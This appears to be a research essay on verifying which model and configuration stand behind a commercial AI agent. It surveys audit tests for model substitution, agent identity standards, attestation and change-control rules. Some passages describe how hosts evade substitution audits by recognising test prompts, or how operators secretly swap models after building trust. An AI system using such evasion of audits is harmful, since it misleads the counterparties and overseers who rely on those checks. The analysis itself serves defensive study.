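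Here x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the host, E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the host runs the reference model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, so the terms cancel out on average. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a change) of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and watermarking.

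In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 hosted versions differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. A host might have lowered the precision, added a watermark or set something up incorrectly, so a difference doesn't mean the host was cheating. But some versions differed from Meta's weights by more than an entirely different model would have.

The test is easier to evade than these results suggest. Cai and colleagues found that it had less than a 20% chance of detecting when a host stored a smaller model's weights at lower precision. They also describe hosts that use a cheaper model for only some requests, or that recognise familiar test questions and send those to the genuine model. Classifiers trained on writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its lower-precision copy. A stronger test uses the probabilities the model assigned to each token, but many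 hosts don't disclose them.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses hosts that substitute another model only occasionally. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it would find each answer:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A score above 3 suggests that another model wrote the answer. Honest hosts use different settings, which can make all their answers look somewhat unusual, so the auditor first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

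In 13 of 16 settings, API-TAIL with 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of catching a host that replaced one answer in ten. Across 26 real services, it wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also needed a few minutes of GPU time. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', caught none of the same substitutions when calibrated to tolerate the same range of settings. But API-TAIL failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the model's previous release, served from its developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. Doubling the requests didn't help.

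Even a good test can flag honest hosts. Suppose ten of 100 hosts cheat, and a test catches 70% of cheating hosts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would flag about seven cheating hosts and four or five honest ones, so a customer should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

The bearing maker would find these tests hard to use on the pump firm's agent. How surprising an answer is depends on the prompt, which the bearing maker can't see, and any test questions would have to pass through the firm's scaffold. API-TAIL is also designed to ignore system prompts and differences in precision, because honest hosts vary in both, but a supplier might care about those changes. The firm is better placed to test its own host, especially if it uses past purchasing tasks that the host won't recognise as an audit, but the bearing maker would have to trust the firm's report. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel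 Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display as evidence, but a purchasing agent has little reason to show those to a supplier.

### Checking the operator instead

Checking the operator requires much less technical infrastructure, and the bearing maker can check the register and the delegation once and rely on the result for many orders. But the bearing maker may not discover a mistake until an invoice goes unpaid, whereas a failed attestation can stop a deal before any bearings leave the warehouse.

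An identifiable operator can also make a legally binding promise about its agent's configuration. The pump firm could promise in its supply contract to use only the registered configuration and to keep its logs. If it broke the promise, the bearing maker could sue, and a court could order the firm to produce its records. Such a promise can cover things that are hard to prove technically, including the secret part of the prompt. But it is useful only if the bearing maker suspects a breach, the records are accurate and the firm can pay damages.

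The table shows what each kind of check costs and whom the counterparty still has to trust.

| Anchor | Method | Cost | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Company register and signed delegation, with a court if there is a dispute | Small at first, possibly more than the debt if the case goes to court | The register, the identity provider and the operator's ability to pay |
| Weight hash | Attestation of the machine that runs the model | About 1–8% of throughput in well-configured systems, 30–40% with some standard software | The chip's manufacturer, the people with access to the machine and the measured code |
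| Weight hash | Proof of inference | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | The source of the commitment and the software that checks the proof |
| Weight hash | Statistical test, which can't confirm an exact hash | Less than $1 in fees per audit, plus access to the claimed model | That the host doesn't recognise the test, and that the substitute is different enough to detect |
| Deployment configuration | Attestation of the scaffold, prompt and tools, and of the model's host | The GPU overhead above, plus the work of running and checking a second protected machine | The same parties as for attesting the model, plus the auditor of any secret parts and the providers of outside tools |

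## What do the agent identity systems now in use or in draft tie an identity to?

The bearing maker can check a weight hash or deployment digest only if the agent's credentials contain one. The identity systems that companies and standards bodies have produced so far mostly leave both out. If the vendor replaced the model behind the pump firm's agent overnight, the agent would keep the same identifier under every system described here, though in one case the firm might have to update a record first.

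### Names tied to a web address

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for automated programs that visit websites, and the IETF is developing it as a standard. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the working group's September draft. It works like this:

1. The agent's operator, or the company that supplies the agent, publishes a list of public keys at a web address.
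2. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes the address of the list.
3. The website fetches the list over an encrypted connection and checks the signature against it.
4. If the signature is valid, the website treats the address as the agent's identifier. It can then use the address to recognise, limit or block the agent.

The identifier is the address, not the key, so the operator can change keys without losing its record. It publishes the new key alongside the old one, which it later removes. Changing the model affects neither the address nor the keys.

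Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't reveal who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also doesn't stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another, because they designed it for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A new address is therefore the kind of easily replaced pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick analysed. An old address can also pass to someone else. If the pump firm let its domain name lapse, whoever bought it could publish new keys there and take over the agent's identifier.

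A signature is only required to cover the name of the website and the address of the key list. If it covers nothing else, someone who captures the signature on a catalogue search could attach it to an order for 10,000 bearings at the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A supplier that accepts orders this way should also require the agent to sign the type of request, the page it addresses and a hash of the order.

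A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), lets an operator publish a description of its agent. It defines fields for a name, contact details, keys, the purpose of the visits and the expected amount of traffic, but none for the model or the system prompt. Almost all the fields are optional.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that began at Google and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, also uses published descriptions. An agent that accepts tasks from other agents publishes an agent card at a fixed address on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include a name, a description, a version, the agent's skills and the addresses where the agent accepts messages. It may also name the organisation that provides the agent. Neither that page's list of fields nor Google Cloud's list for an older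 card format has an entry for the model or prompt.

The publisher can sign its card. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signing software puts the card into a standard format, and the recipient checks the signature with a key from a published set. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that this prevents an attacker from altering the card to send messages to another host or remove a login requirement. But signing and checking are both optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that the recipient needs its own rules about which signers to accept, because anyone can produce a mathematically valid signature.

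The publisher decides what goes in the version field, so the field may not show a change of model. The pump firm would have to sign the card again if it gave the new model's agent a new version number, but the old signature would remain valid if it left the number alone. The card may also belong to the wrong party for the bearing maker's purposes. It describes an agent that receives tasks, so if the pump firm's agent only sends orders to the bearing maker's agent, the bearing maker is the one that needs a card.

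### Names that a company approves or manages

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is for merchants who receive orders from shopping agents. The agent signs its request using the same web standard as Web Bot Auth, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. Visa decides which agents can take part. It vets them for trust and reliability, and each approved agent gets its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa says the signed information covers the agent's intention to view or buy a product, data that helps the merchant recognise the consumer, and payment, none of which describes the model.

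Visa's approval gives a merchant more assurance than a web address alone, because someone has examined the agent. But the examination can go out of date. If Visa vetted an agent in March and its developer replaced the model in April, the agent's key would still work, and the merchant wouldn't notice the change unless Visa suspended the key pending a new review.

Many organisations use Microsoft's Entra to manage their employees' logins and permissions, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. As Microsoft describes it, an administrator or developer first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the login credentials and names the organisation that built the agent. Agent identities created from the blueprint inherit permissions from it.

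Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor. *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* makes the sponsor accountable for the agent's purpose and for reviewing its access, while an owner handles the technical configuration. The sponsor is accountable to the organisation, which isn't the same as being liable to a supplier. But if an outsider complained, the pump firm could use the record to find the person in charge.

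Microsoft compares an Agent ID to a car's vehicle identification number. A car keeps that number when its engine is replaced, and an Agent ID would presumably also stay the same after the overnight change of model, because none of the fields described above depends on the model.

### A name on a blockchain

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* gives each agent a numbered token in a blockchain registry. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, description and the addresses where others can reach it. The token's owner can edit the file, appoint someone else to manage it, or transfer the token. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, the registry also records the agent's operational wallet separately from the token's owner.

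The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) tied each agent's number to a web domain and a blockchain address. The later switch to a standard kind of token let owners list their agents in existing marketplaces for digital collectibles. It also made agent names easy to trade, as in Tadelis's model. The blockchain records every transfer of a token, but not a sale of the company that owns it or a change of the agent's AI model.

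A second registry stores feedback under the agent's number, so the feedback remains after a transfer or a change of model. Suppose clients gave an agent an average of 95 out of 100 over 190 deals, and a worse model then earned an average of 50 over the next ten. The overall average would still be about 93. Ethereum's text allows optional tags on each score, and each tag has room for 32 bytes, the exact length of a SHA-256 hash. If clients had a digest of the agent's current deployment that they could trust, they could tag their scores with it and average only the scores for that configuration.

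A third registry records checks by independent validators, who might rerun a job or verify a proof or an attestation from trusted hardware. An agent's owner could use it to publish evidence about the model, but the standard doesn't require this. One developer objected in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread that the language model isn't part of the agent's signature, even though it can greatly affect behaviour. Another contributor pointed out that the standard doesn't specify how to confirm that a running agent follows its declared description.

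*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), an add-on standard, only partly answers these objections. It defines five kinds of verification for registered agents, which cover the token, media content, contract code, web application and wallet. Each could expose a badly secured agent, but none checks which model the agent uses.

### Names for running programs

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each running program a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE's reference software, SPIRE, inspects a program before issuing one, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. Depending on what the organisation has registered, SPIRE may check the user account the program runs under, the cloud machine it runs on, or the digest of its container image (a package containing the program and the files it needs).

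SPIFFE comes closest of the systems in this group to checking a configuration, because SPIRE can check a container's digest. If the pump firm kept the model's weights in the container and had registered the digest, a new model would change the digest, and SPIRE would not issue a certificate until the firm registered the new digest. The program would then get a certificate with the same identifier as before. However, the firm rents its model, so the container holds only the program that calls it, and SPIRE would not detect a change of model. In both cases the bearing maker would see the certificate but not the digest.

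AIMS, an individual draft submitted to the IETF's working group on workload identity, applies this approach to AI agents. It adds tokens that an agent can use only by signing each request with its private key, and credentials that link the agent to its owner. Otsuka and colleagues report that the security section of the March 2026 version still contained only a placeholder. They also report, citing a conference talk, that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE and related standards in production.

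### What the comparison shows

The table applies the overnight test to each system.

| System | What the identifier names | Who vouches for it | After an overnight change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A web address that lists the agent's keys | Whoever controls the address; the agent signs each request | Same identifier |
| A2A agent card | An agent at a web address, with its skills | The card's publisher, if it signs the card | Same address; the publisher may change the version and sign again |
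| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved | Visa approves the agent, which signs its own requests | Same key, unless Visa withdraws its approval |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent's account in an organisation's directory | Microsoft's login service, which issues the access tokens | Presumably the same identifier |
| ERC-8004 | A numbered token on a blockchain | The token's owner | Same number; the owner may edit the registration file |
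| SPIFFE | A running program | The organisation's identity server, after inspecting the program | Same identifier, though the organisation may have to register a new container first |
| AIMS draft | A running program and its owner | An identity server of the SPIFFE kind | As for SPIFFE |

These systems tie an identity to an account, a web address or a running program. At most, they let the operator describe the model and the prompt. An operator can mention its model in the free text of an A2A card or an ERC-8004 file, but neither format has a model field that a counterparty's software could check.

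The names are also weaker than the operator anchor. A Web Bot Auth address or an ERC-8004 number shows the bearing maker that the same party still controls the identifier, but not which company to sue. Visa and the organisation behind an Entra account will usually know more about who that party is, although a merchant may have to ask them. A supplier selling on credit would therefore still want a signed delegation from an identified company.

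Nobody can say with confidence how widely these systems are used. Many of the adoption figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite come from companies that sell identity or security products and have an interest in showing that the problem is large.

### Guidance from standards bodies and governments

Official guidance has mostly dealt with permissions and accountability. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, proposes tokens that name the user and the agent separately. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as an improvement on letting the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent's actions look like the user's.

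The OpenID Foundation's paper also relies on sending a consent request to the user's phone when the agent needs approval. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents. At thirty seconds each, 200 requests a day would take an hour and forty minutes of the user's time. An operator could require approval only for large or unusual orders, but the rest would then go ahead without a person's approval.

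NIST's 2026 concept paper leaves open what an agent's identity should be tied to. It covers authentication, authorisation, reliable records of who did what, prompt injection and governance. A NIST centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to turn these themes into standards that let different systems work together.

Singapore's *Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, offers principles, including accountability and human oversight, but doesn't define an identifier. Draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency in October 2025 is more specific. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it lists identity spoofing as a threat and calls for a registry of trusted agents, verifiable credentials and short-lived access tokens. It also bars agents from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorisation. A companion discussion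 paper treats agent identity and delegation as unsolved.

### The container and its contents

Otsuka and colleagues drew on about 80 sources and rated ten standards, regulations and guides. They rated only SPIFFE, together with the IETF's related work, as ready for use, and only for identifying programs, not for deciding what those programs may do. They rated five others as partial solutions: A2A, the AIMS draft, the OpenID Foundation's proposals, OAuth 2.0 and MCP. They criticised MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, because an agent that logs in to a server can use every tool on it without a separate check for each.

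SAML, an older login standard built around browser sessions, failed outright. The EU digital identity wallets required by the eIDAS 2.0 regulation are meant for citizens. The other two documents, NIST's concept paper and a list of agent security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, give general guidance but don't specify an identity system that developers can directly implement.

Otsuka and colleagues' main finding is that all the current mechanisms authenticate a container, such as a token, certificate or signed card, but not its contents, by which they mean the model's weights, its system prompt and the intention behind its next action. An agent with valid credentials could therefore start following an attacker's instructions just after it logs in.

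The systems compared here, including several that Otsuka and colleagues did not rate, support this finding, although a later passage in their survey is hard to reconcile with it because it states that a credential proves which model is running. Trusted hardware can already attest to weights and prompts with fairly modest overhead where the host supports it, so credentials omit them partly because systems have not adopted this attestation. It is much harder to establish whether an agent will act as its operator intends, and no certificate for the agent's files can do so. Otsuka and colleagues' conclusion that engineering alone will not close the gaps is therefore convincing for intention, but much less so for weights and prompts.

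Some systems in draft are also exceptions. Agentic JWT includes the system prompt in its checksum. Otsuka and colleagues describe a research framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity.

### Why the model is missing

One explanation for tying identity to keys and domains is that both were already in use. Web Bot Auth relies on the encrypted connections and key formats that websites already use, SPIFFE issues ordinary certificates, and ERC-8004 uses a type of token that existing wallets can hold. Meunier and Major want websites to need only a small change, such as searching their logs for an address they can verify instead of an IP address that anyone might have rented. Checking which model an agent runs would require its host to provide special hardware or proofs that take a lot of computation,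 and the host may not offer either.

Frequent updates are another likely reason. If the pump firm had forty suppliers and edited its prompt every week, the suppliers would have to approve a new configuration-based identifier 2,080 times a year in total. Meunier and Major list continuity of trust as their first objective, which an identifier that lapsed with each new model would defeat. They designed their identifier to survive even a change of keys.

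Commercial secrecy explains part of the pattern. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a principle that agents can work together without sharing their internal plans or how their tools work. Secrecy is a good reason to keep a prompt off a public card, but a weaker reason to leave out a salted hash of the prompt.

The most direct evidence is what the systems are for. Meunier and Major list eight uses that the working group has discussed, including limiting traffic, controlling access and auditing a bot's behaviour. Six need only the agent's web address, the other two need its domain, and none requires identifying the model. A website does not need to know which model an agent runs on to block it for sending a thousand requests a second, but a supplier deciding whether to extend thirty days' credit has more reason to want to know.

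The existing systems can carry this information if suppliers start to ask for it. An agent using Web Bot Auth can add extra signed lines to a request, and the owner of an ERC-8004 token can store extra data on the blockchain. The pump firm could use either method to send its current deployment digest under a lasting name, though the bearing maker would still need an attestation to confirm the digest.

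## Which changes should keep an identifier, and which should end it?

A supplier can't tell whether last year's record still counts from a name that survives every change, or from a deployment digest that lapses with every edit. Practice in other fields where software changes under a fixed name suggests four rules. A name could carry over only if the new version is identical to the old one, or if the same party signed both, or if both have the same tested properties, or if the change stays within limits the maker declared beforehand.

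### Identical code or the same signer

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment in some of its processors, runs programs in protected regions of memory called enclaves. A program in an enclave can seal data, which means encrypting it for storage with a key that only that processor can derive. The developer chooses whether later programs need identical code or the same signer to derive the key again.

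Intel (2016) explains that each enclave has two identities. MRENCLAVE is a hash of every step in building and starting the enclave, so a new build gets a new value. MRSIGNER represents the authority that signed the enclave, so it is the same for everything that authority signs. A key based on MRSIGNER also depends on a product number and a security version number, which the developer raises after fixing a vulnerability. According to insujang's *Intel SGX Sealing* (2017), an enclave can get such a key only if it has the same signer and product number, and a security version at least as high as the key's.

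Suppose the pump firm runs its agent's program in an enclave and seals the price history. The firm then releases an update that raises the security version from 3 to 4.

| Program that tries to read the data | Data sealed to MRENCLAVE | Data sealed to MRSIGNER |
|---|---|---|
| The old build, after a restart | Readable | Readable |
| The update, reading data that the old build sealed | Unreadable | Readable |
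| The old build, reading data that the update sealed | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Another firm's program | Unreadable | Unreadable |

*Innovative Technology for Attestation and Sealing* (2013), an Intel paper, describes how an updated build requests the old build's key, unseals the data and reseals it under its own key. If someone then reinstalls the faulty old build, it can't read the newer data.

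Intel's simplified sealing function ties data to the signer by default, probably because few developers want every update to lock users out of their data. But the signer could give the same product number to a different program, which could then read the sealed data. A supplier that carried over an agent's record in the same way would be trusting the signer with every future version.

SGX also has a feature that would suit system prompts. Fortanix's *Upcoming Intel SGX Features Explained* describes a 64-byte configuration value that the developer can set when the enclave loads. It affects the identity that the enclave proves to outsiders but isn't part of the signed code. The pump firm could keep one signed program and put a 32-byte hash of the current prompt in this field. The bearing maker would then see a familiar program with a new prompt rather than an unknown program.

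### How apps keep their names

Mobile phones apply the same-signer rule on a much larger scale. According to Google's *How app updates work*, Android accepts an update if it has the same application ID, a version code at least as high, and either the same signing certificate or proof that the developer properly replaced the old one. These conditions don't restrict what the new code does, so a developer could turn a torch app into a messaging app under the same ID. If the signatures don't match, the user has to uninstall the old app, which erases its data.

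The certificate doesn't have to identify anyone. The Android Open Source Project notes that developers can generate their own certificates without outside permission. A matching signature therefore shows that the same keyholder released both versions, but not the keyholder's identity. Losing the key can also end an app's continuity, because Google can't reset a signing key that the developer manages alone. A name tied to a registered company is easier to recover, since the company can prove its identity by other means and get a new key.

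When a developer sells an app, the app's reputation goes to the buyer. According to Apple's *Overview of app transfer*, the app keeps its permanent ID, ratings and reviews, and users still receive updates. Google also transfers an app's users, ratings and reviews to the new account. A buyer can therefore use a reputation that someone else earned, as in Tadelis's model of traded names. However, Apple does not transfer the merchant ID for Apple Pay, so the buyer has to create its own when it next updates the app.

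### Certifying what a configuration does

Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, objected to exact matching on personal computers. A security chip could report hashes of the software that had started and seal data to those hashes. A routine patch would then make the data inaccessible by changing the hashes. They also pointed out that no content provider could examine every combination of operating system and patch. Providers would probably approve a few mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. A supplier that had to approve agents by hash might similarly accept only those built by the largest vendors.

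They proposed attesting to a computer's properties instead, for instance that it strictly separates one process from another. One version works like this:

1. A trusted third party evaluates a configuration S and signs a certificate stating that S has property P.
2. The security chip signs a report that the computer is running S.
3. The computer proves that the certificate and the report refer to the same configuration, without revealing which one it is.
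4. After an update to a new configuration, a key tied to S can move to it only if a certificate states that the new configuration has the same properties.

The third party must also be able to revoke a certificate when someone finds a fault. Sadeghi and Stüble considered short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying substitute.

This would let the pump firm keep its prompt secret and its identifier stable, provided each new version had the properties that suppliers cared about. But Sadeghi and Stüble admitted that determining or comparing a configuration's properties was difficult, if not impossible, in practice, and their paper did not cover how to evaluate them.

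For an AI agent, the same-properties rule is practical for limits that software enforces, but it takes more testing and is less certain for properties that depend on the model's behaviour. If ordinary code in the payment tool refuses any transfer above 20,000, an auditor can read that code, and the limit will hold whichever model is running. But whether the agent misreads fewer than 1% of orders depends on the model and the prompt, so this has to be tested again after each change. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes 2,300 simulated purchases, so testing weekly edits would take about 120,000 a year. Even then, the tests could miss behaviour that only a rare trigger brings out.

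### Changes declared in advance

Medical-device regulators decide separately whether a manufacturer may change a device without a new review and whether the changed device needs a new identifier. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new filing for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Under this rule, frequent improvements to AI software would require many filings.

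A law of December 2022 lets device manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of guidance the FDA has since replaced, divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can also cover changes the software makes automatically as it learns. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists the same three parts. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

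The limits have to be narrow to be informative. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications. If the pump firm's plan declared that it might use any vendor's model, every replacement would fall within the plan and the bearing maker would learn nothing from it. A more useful plan would cover weekly price updates to the prompt, and new releases of the same model that pass a fixed set of purchasing tests.

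The law also guards against gradual drift. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under the plan, the statute, as published by govinfo, allows a comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. Manufacturers therefore can't chain comparisons so that each device differs slightly from the last and none of the later versions gets a full review.

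Under the US rules in eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013), a device identifier specifies both the version of a device and its labeler, usually the company that sells it under its own label. A change that results in a new version requires a new identifier, even if the FDA approved that change years earlier. But the rules define a version by specifications and performance "within limits set by the labeler", which gives the company considerable discretion over what counts as a new version. A company that relabels a device must assign a new identifier and keep a record linking it to the old one.

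The EU uses three levels of identifier for medical software. MDCG's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), non-binding guidance from a group of national representatives, explains them:

| Identifier | What it covers | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic UDI-DI | Software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design | A change to any of those |
| UDI-DI | A particular version | A change to performance, safety or the interpretation of data, such as a new algorithm; also a new name, version number or critical warning |
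| UDI-PI | A particular minor revision | A bug fix, a security patch or a similar small change |

A supplier could learn from such a scheme that the pump firm's agent was still a purchasing agent but had a new model, or that it had the same model with a small correction. The hard part is deciding which changes are minor. In conventional software, a correction to a few lines of text seldom changes how everything else works, whereas an edit of that size to Grok's prompt disrupted its replies for hours. (The EU AI Act has its own test for new systems, which also depends partly on whether the provider planned for the change.)

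### The six changes under each anchor

The table applies the three anchors to the pump firm's year, with separate rows for a sale of shares and a sale of assets.

| Change | Operator's identifier | Weight hash | Deployment digest | Does the responsible party change? | Is the agent's behaviour likely to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm edits the prompt | Same | Same | New | No | Anything from not at all to drastically |
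| The firm adds a payment tool | Same | Same | New | No | Yes, because it can now send money |
| The firm fine-tunes the model | Same | New, unless a separate adapter holds the change | New | No | Yes, at least when ordering parts |
| The vendor replaces the model | Same | New | New | No | Yes, for better or worse |
| The firm moves to a host with lower precision | Same | New | New | No | Often only slightly, though the host's software may matter |
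| The owners sell their shares | Same | Same | Same | No | No, but the new owners may pay differently |
| The firm sells its assets | New | Same | Same | Yes, for new orders | No, but the buyer may pay differently |

The operator's identifier changes exactly when the responsible party does, but no identifier tracks behaviour as closely.

After a sale of shares, the pump firm is the same legal person and still owes for last month's bearings, so its identifier should continue. But the new owners could run down its bank balance or start paying late. The bearing maker therefore has good reason to ask for notice of a change of control, and to reduce the credit it gives the firm for a while.

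A sale of assets is riskier for a supplier. Suppose the firm owes the bearing maker 30,000 when it sells its factory, its web address and its agent to another company. Unless the buyer takes on the debt or a special rule applies, the bearing maker has to claim the 30,000 from the old company, which may already have paid the sale money to its owners. The agent may go on sending orders from the same address with the same keys. An identifier tied to the operator should therefore end with the sale, even if the buyer would prefer to keep it. *Innovative Technology for Attestation and Sealing* describes Intel's similarly strict approach to the sale of a computer. Before the transfer, the owner can change a value that affects every key available to software. The keys then change, and the old secrets become inaccessible.

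But the agent's record of ordering the right parts is still useful after the assets are sold, because the same configuration is placing the orders, while its record of paying on time is not, because a different company is now paying. Suppliers should therefore file the accuracy record under the configuration and the payment record under the legal person. The buyer's new identifier could link to the old one, as the US rules require for relabelled devices, so that suppliers can find the accuracy record without mistaking the buyer for the old firm.

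### A lasting name with a list of versions

These considerations favour an identity with layers. Some existing designs already separate a permanent name from a changeable fingerprint, as TessIndex does. A fuller scheme for the pump firm would work roughly like this:

1. The agent has a lasting name, and a certificate ties that name to the firm's entry in the company register. The firm can replace its keys, but the name ends if another legal person takes over.
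2. The firm signs a numbered list of deployment digests. Each entry gives the digest, its starting date, the parts that changed and a hash of the previous entry, so the firm can't rewrite an old entry without breaking the later ones.
3. The firm tells its suppliers about a new entry before the agent uses it. Every order includes the current digest, with an attestation if the hosts support it.
4. Suppliers record results under each digest, and give older results less weight according to what has changed since.

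The list should also go into a public log. Otherwise the firm could show one list to the bearing maker and another to a steel supplier.

The discount can be a simple multiplication. In the Beta(1, 9) model used earlier, the predicted failure rate after n clean deals is 1/(10 + n). If the bearing maker keeps only a share w of the old record after a change, 190 clean deals count as 190w. When changes come regularly, with d clean deals between them, the record just before each change eventually settles at

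d / (1 − w).

The table shows the predicted failure rate after a single change and the predicted long-run rate for a firm that edits its prompt every week and places four orders between edits.

| Share of the record kept after each change | After 190 clean deals and one change | In the long run, with weekly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.51% | 0.48% |
| 90% | 0.55% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.95% | 5.6% |
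| 20% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| 0% | 10% | 7.1% |

A single 10% discount barely matters, but one every week leaves the agent with the equivalent of only 40 clean deals. A scheme that discounts routine edits even slightly too much will treat a careful, frequently updated agent almost as if it had no track record. The firm can reduce the problem by grouping its edits or keeping weekly prices outside the prompt.

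### Who should set the discount?

The pump firm knows most about each change, but it gains by calling every change minor. Medical-device rules partly accept this conflict of interest by letting manufacturers assess their own changes, but regulators can inspect the manufacturers. FDA Law Blog raises the possibility that the FDA would refuse a change plan from a manufacturer if an inspection had found failures in how it controls design changes. Suppliers could similarly stop accepting an operator's own labels after finding one that was misleading.

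The bearing maker has a better incentive, because it loses money if the discount is too small, but it sees too few orders after each edit to tell whether the edit raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. Forty suppliers each judging fifty-two edits a year would also duplicate a lot of work.

An insurer or a trading platform could pool results from thousands of agents to estimate how far an agent's past record still applies after each kind of change. An insurer that paid for failed orders would lose money if it discounted past records too little, and lose customers if it discounted them too much. A platform that earned a commission on every sale would have less reason to discount them heavily. Either would need data on real purchases to make these estimates.

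Until such data exist, the supplier should make the final decision, because its own credit is at risk. It could start from a published schedule under which it keeps nearly all of the record after a wording correction, perhaps half after a new model that has passed agreed tests, and none of the evidence about payments after the agent first gets a payment tool. These figures would be guesses, and the supplier should revise them as results come in.

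### Building a record on one model and spending it on another

A dishonest operator could use an excellent model until suppliers trusted its agent, then quietly switch to a cheap one. Suppose the bearing maker accepts an expected loss of 100 per order and, to be safe, assumes it would recover nothing from a failed order. It can then set a credit limit of 100 divided by the predicted failure rate, which is 1,000 for a new agent and 20,000 after 190 clean deals. If the operator announces a new model and the bearing maker keeps 20% of the agent's record, the limit falls to 4,800.

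An operator with the same record at forty suppliers could get 800,000 in credit by hiding the switch, compared with 192,000 by announcing it. If the better model cost an extra 2 per order, building the record over 7,600 orders would have cost only 15,200 more than with the cheaper model. A rule that operators must announce changes therefore needs outside enforcement. An attestation with each order would expose the switch if both the scaffold's machine and the model's host provided one. Otherwise, the supplier must rely on a contract that makes the operator pay for an undeclared change.

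Attestation wouldn't stop an operator that kept the good model and refused to pay. Suppliers could partly protect themselves by weighting past deals by value and limiting each new order to, say, twice the largest one the operator has paid for. The operator would then have to pay for an order of at least 10,000 before it could get 20,000 on credit. Since it could resell the parts, this would slow the fraud more than prevent it. Suppliers would also need to share information about outstanding credit, because each may think 20,000 is safe without knowing that the total is 800,000.

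The discount can also help a bad agent. An agent with ten failures in fifty deals has a predicted failure rate of about 18% in this model, but if a new version wiped its record clean, the prediction would fall to 10%, so its operator would have an incentive to make a pointless change. The supplier can prevent this by calculating the prediction with and without the discount and using the higher one until the new version has passed independent tests or built up its own record. This penalizes an operator that has fixed the fault, but that operator has the most to gain from paying for the tests.

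An operator could also split a major change into many small ones and label each one harmless. The US rule on comparing medical devices suggests comparing each new version with the last independently tested version, rather than with the previous one. If the pump firm had changed its agent's prompt, two tools and model one at a time since that test, the bearing maker would apply the discount for all four changes together.

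## When does a changed AI system count as a new one in EU law?

The EU's AI Act also compares a changed system with an assessed version of it, not with the version just before the change. But its criteria differ from a supplier's: whether the provider planned the change, what the system is now intended for, and whether it still meets the Act's requirements.

The test applies only to high-risk systems. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes the two kinds. One is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. The other is a system intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs as an example. Buying bearings isn't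 on the list, so the pump firm could replace every part of its purchasing agent without triggering the test. The test would apply if the firm had the agent rank job applicants.

The Act calls the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name the provider. A party that uses a system professionally under its own authority is a deployer. (The Act's word "operator" covers both, as well as importers, distributors and others.)

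### The rule for high-risk systems

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it has at least one of two effects:

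- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
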